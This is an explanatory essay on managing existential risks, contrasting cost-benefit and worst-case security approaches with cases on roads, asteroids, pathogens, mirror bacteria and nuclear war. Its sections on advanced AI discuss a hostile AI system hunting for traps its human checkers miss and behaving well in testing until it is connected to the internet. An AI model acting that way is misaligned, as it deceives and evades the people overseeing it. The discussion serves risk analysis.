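# Worst-case and security-style management of existential risks: methods, contrast with statistical risk management, and ethical problems

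## Existential risk and two ways of managing risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. Possible sources usually listed include nuclear war, engineered organisms, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence, and researchers disagree widely about how likely each one is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, dates the first man-made existential risk to the first test of an atomic bomb, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere (*Existential Risks*, 2002). Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time, and nobody could then give the outcome a probability of zero.

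People who manage existential risks can draw on two traditions. Road engineers and insurers mostly practise statistical risk management. They estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is, and weigh the expected loss against the cost of reducing it. People who guard vaults, airports and computer networks lean towards security-style risk management. They start from the worst plausible outcome, give rare extreme events priority over frequent small ones, and refuse to trade some harms against others. The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions about the same hazard. Comparing them requires knowing what each is supposed to protect, and definitions of existential risk differ on this.

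### What counts as existential

Bostrom sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person fares). An existential risk is both global, meaning that it affects all of humankind, and terminal, meaning that it kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be global and horrible, but Bostrom classes both as endurable because humanity could recover.

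The narrowest definition of existential catastrophe covers only extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) refines this definition before rejecting it. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction counts. It also need not be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* evolves into something else, provided the successors are as intelligent and sentient as we are. Greaves then rejects the definition as too narrow because it leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level forever, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, or climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can feed.

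Most of the literature therefore speaks of lost potential. On Bostrom's definition an existential disaster either annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) has a shorter version of the same idea. The weak point is the word "potential". Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with a one per cent chance of being overthrown. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictators have destroyed none of it, since the best future remains possible. She prefers to compare expected values, that is, averages weighted by probability. An event is then an existential catastrophe if

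*V(now) − V(event) > α × [V(now) − V(extinction)]*

where *V(now)* is the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, *V(event)* its expected value if the event happens, *V(extinction)* its expected value if everyone died painlessly today, and α a large fraction, such as a half or nine tenths. Put a free future at 100, and both extinction and a lasting dictatorship at 0. A dictatorship with a one per cent escape hatch then has an expected value of 1, the loss is 99, and the event qualifies. The formula has a price, since it takes extinction as the yardstick of badness. As Greaves admits, some views in population ethics deny that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and people who hold them would need another yardstick. Many of them would still regard permanent tyranny as a catastrophe of the highest order.

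*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review written for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, gives a third, more practical definition. It counts as existential any potential for extinction or for the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. It distinguishes this from global catastrophic risk, the wider class of events that could kill at least a tenth of the world's population but from which recovery is possible. The 1918 influenza fell below even this lower threshold, killing 5.4 per cent of the world's population on the highest estimate.

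The choice among these definitions changes what planners protect. If extinction is the only thing to avoid, a sealed refuge built to keep a few thousand people alive through a nuclear winter succeeds if they survive. Under the other two definitions, it fails unless they can also rebuild. Similarly, someone who fears only extinction can count a world authority's power to inspect every laboratory as pure gain, but someone who worries about lost potential must also count the chance that the authority becomes a permanent tyranny. It is unclear whether that outcome would qualify under the collapse definition, because a society under a stable tyranny has not collapsed.

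The idea of lost potential also depends on a view of what humanity ought to become. One of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster, the "crunch", is a future in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", his word for a society of people greatly enhanced by technology. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the first phase of the field to this transhumanist outlook. Someone who does not share this outlook can accept that permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe but deny that a contented, unenhanced humanity would be one.

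### Statistical risk management: the case of roads

Statistical risk management works well for road safety. Each year the Road Safety Foundation, a British charity, maps the fatal and serious crashes on the country's motorways and main roads. Busy roads tend to have more crashes because they carry more traffic, so analysts divide the number of crashes by the amount of traffic to get a rate. Transport Network's *Major Road Network identified as 'road safety priority'* reports a rate of 41 fatal and serious crashes per billion vehicle-kilometres for the local authority roads that the government has classed as England's major road network. Analysts can use this rate to predict that a stretch carrying 200 million vehicle-kilometres a year should see about eight of these crashes annually. If similar improvements elsewhere have cut crashes by a quarter, improving this stretch should prevent about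 two a year.

Comparing two crashes a year with the cost of a roundabout requires putting a price on the crashes. The usual tool is the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to avoid one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current American figure, for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 after adjustments for prices and incomes. The figure prices a small change in risk and is not meant as the worth of a particular person, but experts still disagree about it. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites W. Kip Viscusi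 of Vanderbilt Law School, who saw "no sound rationale" for the approach of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had proposed to double the adult figure for children.

The last step is to fund the schemes that return more than they cost. Analysts take the crashes of the past six years on each British route, apply the reductions typical of treated routes, convert those reductions into money and compare the total with the typical cost per kilometre. Road Safety GB's *Ambitious investment in safer roads could prevent 17,000 deaths and serious injuries* (2024) reports that £2.5 billion spent on high-return schemes could prevent more than 17,000 deaths and serious injuries over twenty years and save society nearly £9 billion. Schemes that return less than they cost are not funded, even though they too would have saved someone.

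Statistical risk management can address a danger at a particular place before anyone has died there. England's Safer Roads Fund pays for improvements on roads whose layout inspectors have rated as dangerous, instead of relying only on where people have already crashed (Road Safety GB, *Safer Roads Fund will deliver £1.25bn social benefit*, 2026). The Road Safety Foundation's *Saving Lives on Local Roads* estimates that the fund will prevent 2,700 deaths and serious injuries over twenty years, with £5.30 of benefit for each pound spent. But engineers know which layouts are dangerous because many people have crashed on many roads, and because society survived every crash and could learn from it.

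Bostrom lists car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics among the hazards that people learned to handle by trial and error. He argues that this approach cannot work for an existential disaster because nobody would be left in a position to learn from the error, so people have to rely on foresight instead of experience.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The road engineer's procedure is based on expected loss, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. Calculating it requires probabilities. Economists have long distinguished risk in the strict sense, where one can defend a probability, from deep uncertainty, where one can defend none or only a very wide range. Deep uncertainty is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

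Volcanic risk combines a probability that can be estimated from records with one that cannot. Sundaram and Mani contrast Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for an existential catastrophe from eruptions this century with Cassidy and Mani's (2022) estimate of 1 in 6 for an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation. They also report Cassidy and Mani's complaint that the low figure leaves volcanic hazards underfunded. The estimates are for different events, and could both be true if only about one such eruption in 1,700 led to a disaster without recovery. Geologists can check how often large eruptions happen, because these leave deposits to count and date, but there is no record of how often they lead to such a disaster. A planner who multiplies the two probabilities therefore gets a number that looks like a crash rate but rests partly on judgement.

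### The security approach, step by step

A security analyst starts instead with what must not be lost, whether that is the contents of a vault or the survival of the species. The analyst lists the ways an opponent, or nature, could destroy it, then finds and closes the easiest route. Another route is now the easiest, so the analyst repeats the process.

Suppose a laboratory that stores a lethal engineered virus has recorded forty needle injuries, two failed air filters and no thefts. A statistical manager is reassured by the lack of thefts and buys safer needles. A security analyst notices that any technician could copy the freezer key and walk out with a vial. Because a thief needs to succeed only once, the analyst changes the lock first, even though nothing has been stolen.

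*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) explains why attacks are harder to predict than accidents. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so with enough data one can estimate their probability, but attackers change their methods and target the weakest point. If a fault would occur by chance once in a million times, an attacker who controls the conditions that trigger it can exploit it every time, so the original estimate no longer applies.

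They also put the contrast in mathematical terms. A safety engineer usually chooses the design with the lowest average loss over the situations that are likely to arise. A security engineer plays what game theorists call a minimax game, finding the most harmful attack on each design and then choosing the design for which that harm is smallest. A new road layout that prevents nine crashes in ten is a great success, but Qi and colleagues observe that a defence for an AI system often loses much of its standing when researchers show that a single attack can get past it, however many other attacks it stops.

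They do not conclude that security thinking should replace statistical risk management. They warn that a manager who cares only about determined attackers may overlook cheap measures that would prevent many accidents, such as the needle injuries in the imagined laboratory, because those attackers could get around them.

Writers on existential risk apply this argument more widely than its reasoning supports. The one-in-a-million fault becomes a certainty only because an intelligent opponent looks for it. Nothing directs an asteroid towards undefended places, and a natural event with odds of one in a million keeps those odds. The argument applies well to a terrorist with an engineered pathogen, less well to the accidental escape of the same pathogen, and hardly at all to a supervolcano. Treating hazards without an opponent the same way requires other grounds, chiefly that the loss would be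 ruin, from which there is no recovery, or that no probability estimate can be defended.

| | Statistical risk management | Security-style risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How much harm should we expect, and what would it cost to reduce it? | What is the worst that could plausibly happen, and by what route? |
| Evidence used | Records of past events, measures of exposure, results of earlier improvements | Maps of the system and its weak points, knowledge of what an opponent could do, attempts to break in |
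| Treatment of rare events | They count in proportion to their probability | Extreme ones come first, even if their probability is tiny or unknown |
| Treatment of trade-offs | Lives, injuries and money share one scale, so a large enough gain can offset any loss | Some losses are not for sale at any price |
| Test of success | Harm falls, and by more than the measure cost | No known route to the worst outcome stays open |

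### Three commitments

The right-hand column combines three commitments that people often accept or reject together. Worst-case reasoning means judging an option by its worst plausible outcome rather than its average outcome. Its strictest form is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Priority for rare extreme events is a separate commitment. Statistical managers also count such events, but weigh them by expected loss. Suppose that some hazard has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is 8,000 deaths a year, and at the American value of $14.2 million per death, it would be worth spending up to about $114 billion a year to remove the hazard. A statistical manager would rank it no higher than a road network that reliably kills 8,000 people a year, because the expected deaths are equal. A security-minded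 planner would put the extinction hazard first, because a society can mourn its road deaths and build better roads, but can do nothing after extinction.

A statistician can partly reply that the calculation left out everyone who would have lived later. Bostrom notes that counting future generations increases the harm of an existential disaster by a further factor, which depends on how much one discounts their welfare. With them included, ordinary arithmetic may rank extinction first without any special rule, so the dispute is more about what to count than about how to reason.

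The third commitment, refusal of certain trade-offs, goes beyond either kind of arithmetic. People who hold it will not accept a higher chance of losing the protected thing in exchange for cheaper energy or faster medical progress, however large the gain. Philosophers call the strongest version lexical priority. In practice, someone can adopt one of the three commitments without the others. An official can work out the worst case in detail, for example, and then use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to prepare for it. So an objection to one commitment may not apply to the other two.

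### Two senses of "security"

Engineers often distinguish safety, preventing a system from harming its surroundings, from security, protecting the system from attackers. Chinese and Russian each have one word for both (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), and Qi and colleagues point out that the parties to nuclear weapons talks had to settle the difference before they could cooperate. In the engineers' terms, managing existential risk has a safety goal, protecting humanity, and uses a security method to reach it.

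The word "security" has a different ambiguity that matters more for the ethics. It can mean the method of analysis set out above, which examines threats, weak points and worst cases. It can also mean a form of politics in which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and claim powers they would not otherwise have, which scholars of international relations call securitisation. Either can exist without the other. Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors under ordinary regulation. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law that obliges makers of medical devices to consider attacks on them, as well as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires national disaster planners to assess catastrophic risks. Neither law needed a state of emergency. A government can also proclaim a mortal danger without asking which route to disaster is the easiest, or whether its new powers would close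 it.

Writers on existential risk sometimes move directly from analyzing risks to claiming what may be done about them. Bostrom writes that existential risks threaten everybody, that markets may undersupply protection against them, and that respect for national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major one. The point about markets is economic, but the claim about sovereignty needs a further premise about who may override a state, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. An analysis of weak points cannot supply that premise.

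## Deciding whether a hazard calls for worst-case treatment

Planning against the worst outcome takes money and attention, and often means giving up something that does a lot of good, so it needs a better justification than that a disaster is conceivable. Four justifications recur in the literature, and each can serve as a test of a hazard. The loss may be ruin. People may face the hazard repeatedly, so that a small chance each time adds up. There may be no track record and no way to get one. Or an adversary may adapt to people's defences. The tests support different conclusions, and a hazard that passes one may fail another.

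### Ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) bases its case for precaution on the difference between ruin and recoverable loss. A gambler can win back half his money, for example, but cannot place another bet once he has lost all of it. The paper represents a system's fortunes as a line that moves up and down above a floor, called an absorbing barrier in mathematics. The system can recover from even a severe loss if the line stays above the floor, but if the line touches the floor it stops for good, however promising its future looked.

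They conclude that cost-benefit analysis fails when ruin is possible. They measure harm as the total destruction over the time it lasts, so permanent destruction is infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. By this measure, destroying everything is also far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, because a society that loses a tenth keeps its future.

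This is why they insist that the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against serious harm before anyone has established its probability, is not a form of risk management. They use "risk management" to mean dealing with limited gains and losses whose probabilities are known. Precaution applies where harm could spread through the whole system and be irreversible. The only strategy in such cases is to avoid actions that can end in ruin, or to change them until they cannot. Great harm alone does not call for precaution, so they leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, since a reactor accident damages one region and scientists have studied the risks extensively.

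The argument is weakest where it treats ruin as an infinite loss. If every chance of ruin is infinitely bad, a one-in-two chance is no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance, and a planner cannot tell which to tackle first. The loss is also finite if humanity will die out some day anyway. Taleb and colleagues do not apply the reasoning consistently either. They treat some risks as having practically zero probability, on the ground that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, and elsewhere in the paper they recommend multiplying probability by consequence. A more modest version of the argument still holds. Ruin destroys all later gains as well as present ones, so planners have good reason to put it ahead of recoverable disasters that would kill as many people on average, though they still need to consider how likely it is.

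### Repeated exposure

Someone who accepts a small chance of ruin this year will probably accept it next year too. If the yearly chance is *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of ruin at some point in *n* years is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

A yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin accumulates to 9.5 per cent over 100 years, 50 per cent over 693 years and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. Taleb and colleagues infer that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. They reject the defence that a particular gamble is a one-off, because the reasoning that justifies it would also justify the next one.

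The formula assumes that *p* stays constant and that each repetition carries an independent risk. These assumptions do not always hold. If the yearly chance of ruin started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every century, the total chance would never exceed about 18 per cent. A temporary danger is therefore much less alarming than a permanent one with the same odds this year. Repetition also adds little risk when the uncertainty is about a fixed fact of nature. Some physicists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but testing an identical bomb the next day would have added no new risk, because the reaction was either possible or impossible.

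Repetition is also harmless to the species without ruin, as with the road crashes that engineers count and reduce.

### No track record

Bostrom argues against managing existential risks by trial and error, partly because nobody would survive to learn from the error. He also argues that people have developed no mechanisms, biological or cultural, for managing these risks. Their institutions, moral norms and security policies grew out of recurring dangers such as epidemics and wars, and may not suit a danger that can happen only once. Fear is also a poor guide, because nobody has ever witnessed such a disaster. He therefore wants people to accept the moral and economic burdens of acting early.

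A record without disasters is weak evidence about how likely a rare disaster is. If the chance of all-out nuclear war were one per cent a year, there would still be about a 50 per cent chance of going seventy years without one. Taleb and colleagues compare people who take comfort from such a record to someone who survives a round of Russian roulette and decides that the game is safe. They also cite the financial crisis of 2008. Economic figures from the 1980s onwards looked so stable that the period became known as "the great moderation", but financial firms were becoming so dependent on one another that a small shock could spread to all of them.

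They add that doubt about a model should make people more cautious, so someone who distrusts climate models has more reason to worry than someone who trusts them. If a model may be wrong, the real range of outcomes is wider than the predicted one, which makes ruin more likely. Good outcomes at the other extreme also become more likely, but they can't help a society that has already collapsed.

How much extra uncertainty raises the chance of ruin depends on the tails of the distribution, meaning how far extreme cases can lie from the average. Human weight has thin tails, since no adult weighs as much as ten average adults, while wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion. If the tails are thin, extra uncertainty might raise the chance of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30, which is still negligible. If they are fat, the chance is much higher to begin with and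 the increase matters. A planner therefore needs to know something about how a hazard works before treating uncertainty about it as alarming.

### An adversary, and other reasons to assume the worst

An opponent who looks for weak points can make an unlikely failure likely. People who work on AI safety often assume the worst for quite different reasons. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) criticizes them for conflating these reasons, a mistake he says he had also made.

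Suppose a company has built a hostile AI system, and ten clever people check every action it proposes for hidden traps. The system will look for a trap that they miss. The company is not safe just because few of the system's possible actions would be disastrous, and blocking only some of those achieves very little. A critic who finds the danger far-fetched has to show that there is no adversary, or that the disastrous actions do not exist or are too hard to find.

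The process that trains an AI system, by contrast, adjusts the system in small steps to improve its performance. It may happen to produce a hostile system, but it is not designed to. The risk therefore depends on how common hostile systems are among those that training could produce, and the critic and the pessimist should argue about that frequency. If half of the possible systems would be safe, Shlegeris reckons that humanity would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving.

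People make other worst-case assumptions without predicting that they will come true. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they know this is usually false, because a method that works under that assumption also works under easier ones. Someone may also want to block many unlikely failures, such as a terrorist getting a job labelling training data and corrupting it. Blocking any one of them may hardly seem worth the trouble, but risk compounds across possible failures as it does across years, so a hundred independent failures with a 1 in 1,000 chance each give a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one happens.

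Effort may also do more good in some situations than in others. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, *s*, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as progress catches up with the difficulty of the problem. A small step forward then raises *s* in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when *s* is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when it is 1 or 99 per cent. The same work therefore achieves about twenty-five times as much when success and failure are equally likely. People who think success is likely should therefore work on situations worse than they expect, but for people who think failure is likely, the same reasoning favours working on situations better than they expect and so counts against assuming the worst.

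Mary Phuong, whom he credits, reduces the list to the questions of when people should expect things to go badly and when they should concentrate on the cases where things do. Of the four tests, only the presence of an adversary gives a reason to expect the worst outcome. The possibility of ruin is a reason to work on an outcome even though it may be unlikely, and the lack of a record is a reason to distrust a reassuringly low estimate. Repetition does make the outcome more probable, but one can calculate the increase if one knows the yearly chance.

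### Schneier's objection

Bruce Schneier, a security professional, criticizes worst-case thinking in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010). He describes it as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain, which substitutes imagination for analysis. He argues that people who think this way consider the risks of a decision but not its benefits, and expect anyone proposing an action to prove that disaster is impossible. The same reasoning can justify opposite policies, since a nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it the power might run out and society collapse. Worst-case thinking also makes ignorance a reason for action, because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with what they fear.

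Schneier is right about most of his examples. Parents who lock their children in the house for fear of predators, and airport staff who search 93-year-old women, are guarding against losses that society would survive and has records of. Because terrorists are adversaries, airports do have reason to look for their own weak points, but not to close every one whatever the burden. A defender of worst-case planning for existential risks can accept all this and reply that the objection applies only to hazards that fail the tests. For a hazard that passes them, the calculation he wants requires probabilities that nobody has. A commenter on the essay argued similarly that, for unique events, a made-up probability distribution is worse than admitted ignorance, and cited as evidence the formulas used to price mortgage derivatives before the banking collapse.

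That reply depends on applying the tests strictly. Taleb and colleagues conclude that genetically modified crops fall squarely under the precautionary principle. They argue that the crops crossbreed with wild plants, that they made up almost 90 per cent of American maize and 94 per cent of soybeans in 2014, and that nobody tests the resulting foods on people before they go on sale. If so, exposure is wide and perhaps irreversible. But they describe no route from a modified maize plant to extinction or permanent collapse, and appeal instead to "unknown downsides". Their closest example is the nineteenth-century potato famine, a terrible but local disaster. Schneier's complaint is fair here. A hazard should pass the ruin test only if someone can describe how the harm would spread everywhere and last. Taleb and colleagues apply much the same standard to the Loch Ness monster, since even a real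 one could harm nobody away from the lake.

They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky action, who must show with scientific near-certainty that it is safe, a weaker standard than proving disaster impossible. Bostrom is closer to Schneier, warning that strong burden-of-proof rules easily become simplistic.

### Asteroids: ruin with a track record

A large asteroid plainly passes the ruin test. The impact of an object about 10 kilometres wide is still the most likely cause of the dinosaurs' extinction, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) lists objects wider than one kilometre as a possible threat to civilisation. But asteroids do not adapt to defences, and past impacts have left a record. Bostrom observes that impacts by smaller objects help to quantify the chance of a species-destroying one, whereas most serious existential risks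 have no precedent.

In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) show how such a calculation works. They simulated five million asteroids over 150 years and found that three hit the Earth, which gives each asteroid a yearly chance of 4 in a billion. Roughly 22,800 asteroids wider than 140 metres probably exist, so the chance that one of them hits is about 9 in 100,000 a year, or one impact every 11,000 years. Three hits is a very small sample, but the earlier estimates they list, dating back to 1941, are all within a factor of ten of theirs. They infer that the asteroids still to be found are much like the known ones, except possibly for rare visitors from other star systems.

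For asteroids wider than one kilometre, *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of near-Earth asteroids, estimates one impact every 570,000 to 660,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 6,000 per century. Astronomers can lower this estimate by finding the asteroids and ruling out impacts. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 discovered asteroids of this size and estimates that 50 remain undiscovered. According to ESA's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025), none of the known asteroids is a cause for concern in the foreseeable future. If the risk comes only from the undiscovered ones, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 110,000 per century.

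Asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how observations can change a probability estimate. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to destroy a city but not to threaten humanity's survival. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. On 18 February they raised the estimate to 3.1 per cent, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). A day later they lowered it to 1.5 per cent. On 24 February the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) informed the United Nations that it had fallen to 0.004 per cent.

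The impact probability changed because astronomers learned more about the asteroid's path. They begin with a wide band of places where it might be on the day of a possible impact. Each observation narrows the band, so the probability rises while the Earth is still inside and drops sharply once the Earth falls outside. The chance of a collision with the Moon also rose, from 0.8 to 4.3 per cent, before the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026 and the new data ruled out a lunar impact in 2032. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, report that these data cut the uncertainty more than thirtyfold. They expect the asteroid to pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, and rule out any impact on the Earth in the next 100 years. Waiting for better data was sensible because the danger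 was seven years away and telescopes could settle the question.

Astronomers know much less about what a large impact would do. Nobody has observed how one affects the climate, so researchers rely on evidence from volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and traces of ancient impacts. Nugent and colleagues warn that averaging large impacts with small ones can hide the rare global catastrophe. Analysts can assess asteroid risk statistically, but they still have to report the extreme cases separately.

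### Pathogens, nuclear war and advanced AI

The other three hazards are harder to measure, and they pass the tests in different ways.

| Hazard | Ruin | Adaptive adversary | Track record | Repeated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Yes | No | Good for frequency, poor for global effects | Yes, at a low and known rate |
| Engineered pathogen | Possible | Yes in an attack, no in an accident | Only for natural epidemics and smaller accidents | Yes, while people have the means to make one |
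| Nuclear war | Possible, but uncertain | Yes, but one who would also suffer | None for an all-out war | Yes, while large arsenals exist |
| Advanced AI | Possible, but disputed | Yes if a system is hostile; the training process is not | None for systems far more capable than people | Yes, with each new system |

Natural epidemics are a poor guide to engineered ones. According to Taleb and colleagues, evolution selects against highly lethal pathogens because their hosts die before they can infect others. A designer could try to escape this limit, and Bostrom fears a virus that spreads for a long time before it kills. He also cites Australian researchers who, while working on a contraceptive for mice, accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect people, but the researchers published their work, and he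 suspects that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. An engineered pathogen held by an attacker comes closest to passing all four tests. An accidental release involves no adversary, so a laboratory can use its accident records to reduce leaks, though not to estimate how bad the worst leak would be.

Bostrom counts all-out nuclear war as an existential risk because scientists know too little about its effects on the climate to rule out human extinction, and because survivors might never rebuild civilisation. He excludes a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan. Informed people have also disagreed widely about the probability of war. President Kennedy reportedly once put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even, while the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly thought it certain. Unlike a terrorist bent on destruction, a state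 has reason to avoid an all-out war, because it would probably be destroyed in it. War could also begin with a false alarm, without anyone planning it. The argument for special treatment therefore rests mainly on possible ruin and on how the yearly chance of war compounds, which makes it important to lower that chance and keep it low.

For advanced AI, the result of the adversary test depends on which question is being asked. In 2002 Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer, killing the person who asked. Researchers dispute whether anything like this could happen, and their estimates of the chance range widely. Under Shlegeris's distinction, developers should use worst-case reasoning when they check a system that may already be hostile, but should reason about frequencies when they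 ask how likely training is to produce one. Shlegeris expects that a hostile system would probably wait to attack until its developers had connected it to the internet. If he is right, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of safety, because a hostile system would behave well too.

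## Describing the worst case to plan for

Even when someone can describe how a catastrophe could happen, it is always possible to imagine a worse one. A planner who imagines an influenza that kills two per cent of the people it infects can go on to imagine one that kills twenty per cent, then one that spreads before anyone feels ill, then one that arrives during a war. Nobody can prepare for every such scenario, and a planner who always prepares for the latest one lets whoever imagines the worst disaster set the budget, which is much what Schneier complained of. Worst-case planning therefore needs a rule for deciding which scenarios are too far-fetched to plan for.

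### Where to set the cut-off

British officials plan for a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version of a hazard that they judge plausible enough to prepare for. In a method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Cabinet Office's emergency planners asked departments to write one such scenario for each risk. Each scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and clear enough to compare with the others. The planners also listed a lack of evidence as one reason a department might be unable to assess a risk, which is a problem for hazards with no track record.

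The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, covers 95 risks. Officials describe the worst plausible version of each risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They then score its impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, looking five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards and two years ahead for malicious acts. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill, gets the top score for impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent.

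This works for floods and power cuts, but the scales are too coarse for existential risks. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2 per cent. A 0.2 per cent chance every five years adds up to nearly 4 per cent over a century, which is high for a risk of extinction, yet a hazard a million times less likely falls into the same band. The impact scale has a similar limit. In the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which applies the method to health hazards, the top band for deaths starts at 5,001, so an epidemic that killed 6,000 people in Britain would get the same score for deaths as one that killed everybody.

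Nuclear regulators set the cut-off by the attacker's abilities instead of by the outcome. A design basis threat describes the intentions and capabilities of the people against whom a nuclear site must be protected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains how to write one in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. The state assesses possible attackers, writes the design basis threat from that assessment, bases its security requirements on it, and keeps it up to date. The operator designs the site's protection around this description, which is also the standard for evaluating that protection, as the IAEA explains elsewhere.

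Suppose the written threat for a nuclear plant is eight armed attackers with explosives and one accomplice on the staff. This is specific enough for guards to rehearse against, unlike "terrorism". It also divides responsibility, because the power company only has to be able to stop eight attackers and the state must deal with an army. However, a group that learns the number can send nine. Biosecurity planners could borrow the idea by specifying the skills and equipment of the attacker whom laboratories and DNA suppliers must be able to stop. They would have less room for error, since an attacker beyond the limit could cause a pandemic, while a damaged reactor harms one region. The method does not apply to hazards without an attacker.

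In open-ended scenario work, participants write down every route to disaster they can think of and judge plausibility afterwards. They may find hazards that official criteria would exclude, but someone still has to sort the results. For existential hazards, a sensible way is to sort by mechanism, keeping a scenario if its author can describe every step from the cause to the final loss and no step contradicts what scientists know.

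### From the cause to the failed recovery

An author who accepts that standard has to say what starts the disaster, what path it takes, where people could stop it, how it reaches everyone, and why the survivors could not recover. Mirror bacteria are a good test case because nobody has made one. Many of the molecules of life could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 co-authors, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, warned of the danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*.

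The cause in their scenario is a laboratory that builds a mirror bacterium, which they thought was at least ten years away. The path begins when the bacteria escape or somebody releases them. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria or break them down, and infections could kill people, animals and plants. The bacteria could reach everyone through soil, water and dust, because the viruses that normally prey on bacteria could not infect them. Doctors might treat some patients with suitable antibiotics, but recovery would fail because nobody could treat forests and fields or remove an established population from the environment.

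Laying out the steps shows which ones a sceptic should challenge. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so the bacterium would have to live on nutrients without handedness and might grow too slowly to spread. The step from widespread infection to extinction is also uncertain, since some people might survive behind filters. Researchers can safely study part of the sequence by testing how immune cells respond to nonliving mirror molecules.

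The steps also show that the disaster is easiest to stop at the first one. Adamala and her co-authors recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe. An official register would probably list the hazard too late to prevent that step, because a danger ten years away falls outside a five-year window. UKHSA also considers its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects an unknown "Disease X" to resemble one of its existing scenarios, but those describe familiar kinds of infection and bad weather. None of them closely resembles a microbe that persists in soil and attacks crops as well as people.

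### The pandemic that Britain prepared for

Influenza was the most serious civil emergency in Britain's risk assessments from 2005 until just before Covid-19. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year, because there had been three pandemics in the twentieth century. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, Hallett (2024) concludes that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

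The assessments contained two scenarios for human infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, the scenario for pandemic influenza projected 820,000 deaths, and the one for an emerging disease other than influenza projected 200. The second figure came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which never became a pandemic. The government's expert committee had said that an emerging disease of this kind was likely, but that it could not yet say more about the likelihood or impact. The health department still used SARS as its only model, and planners concluded that a new disease would either be influenza or stay small. They also assumed that basic contact tracing would contain a small outbreak, so they did not consider what tracing at pandemic scale would require.

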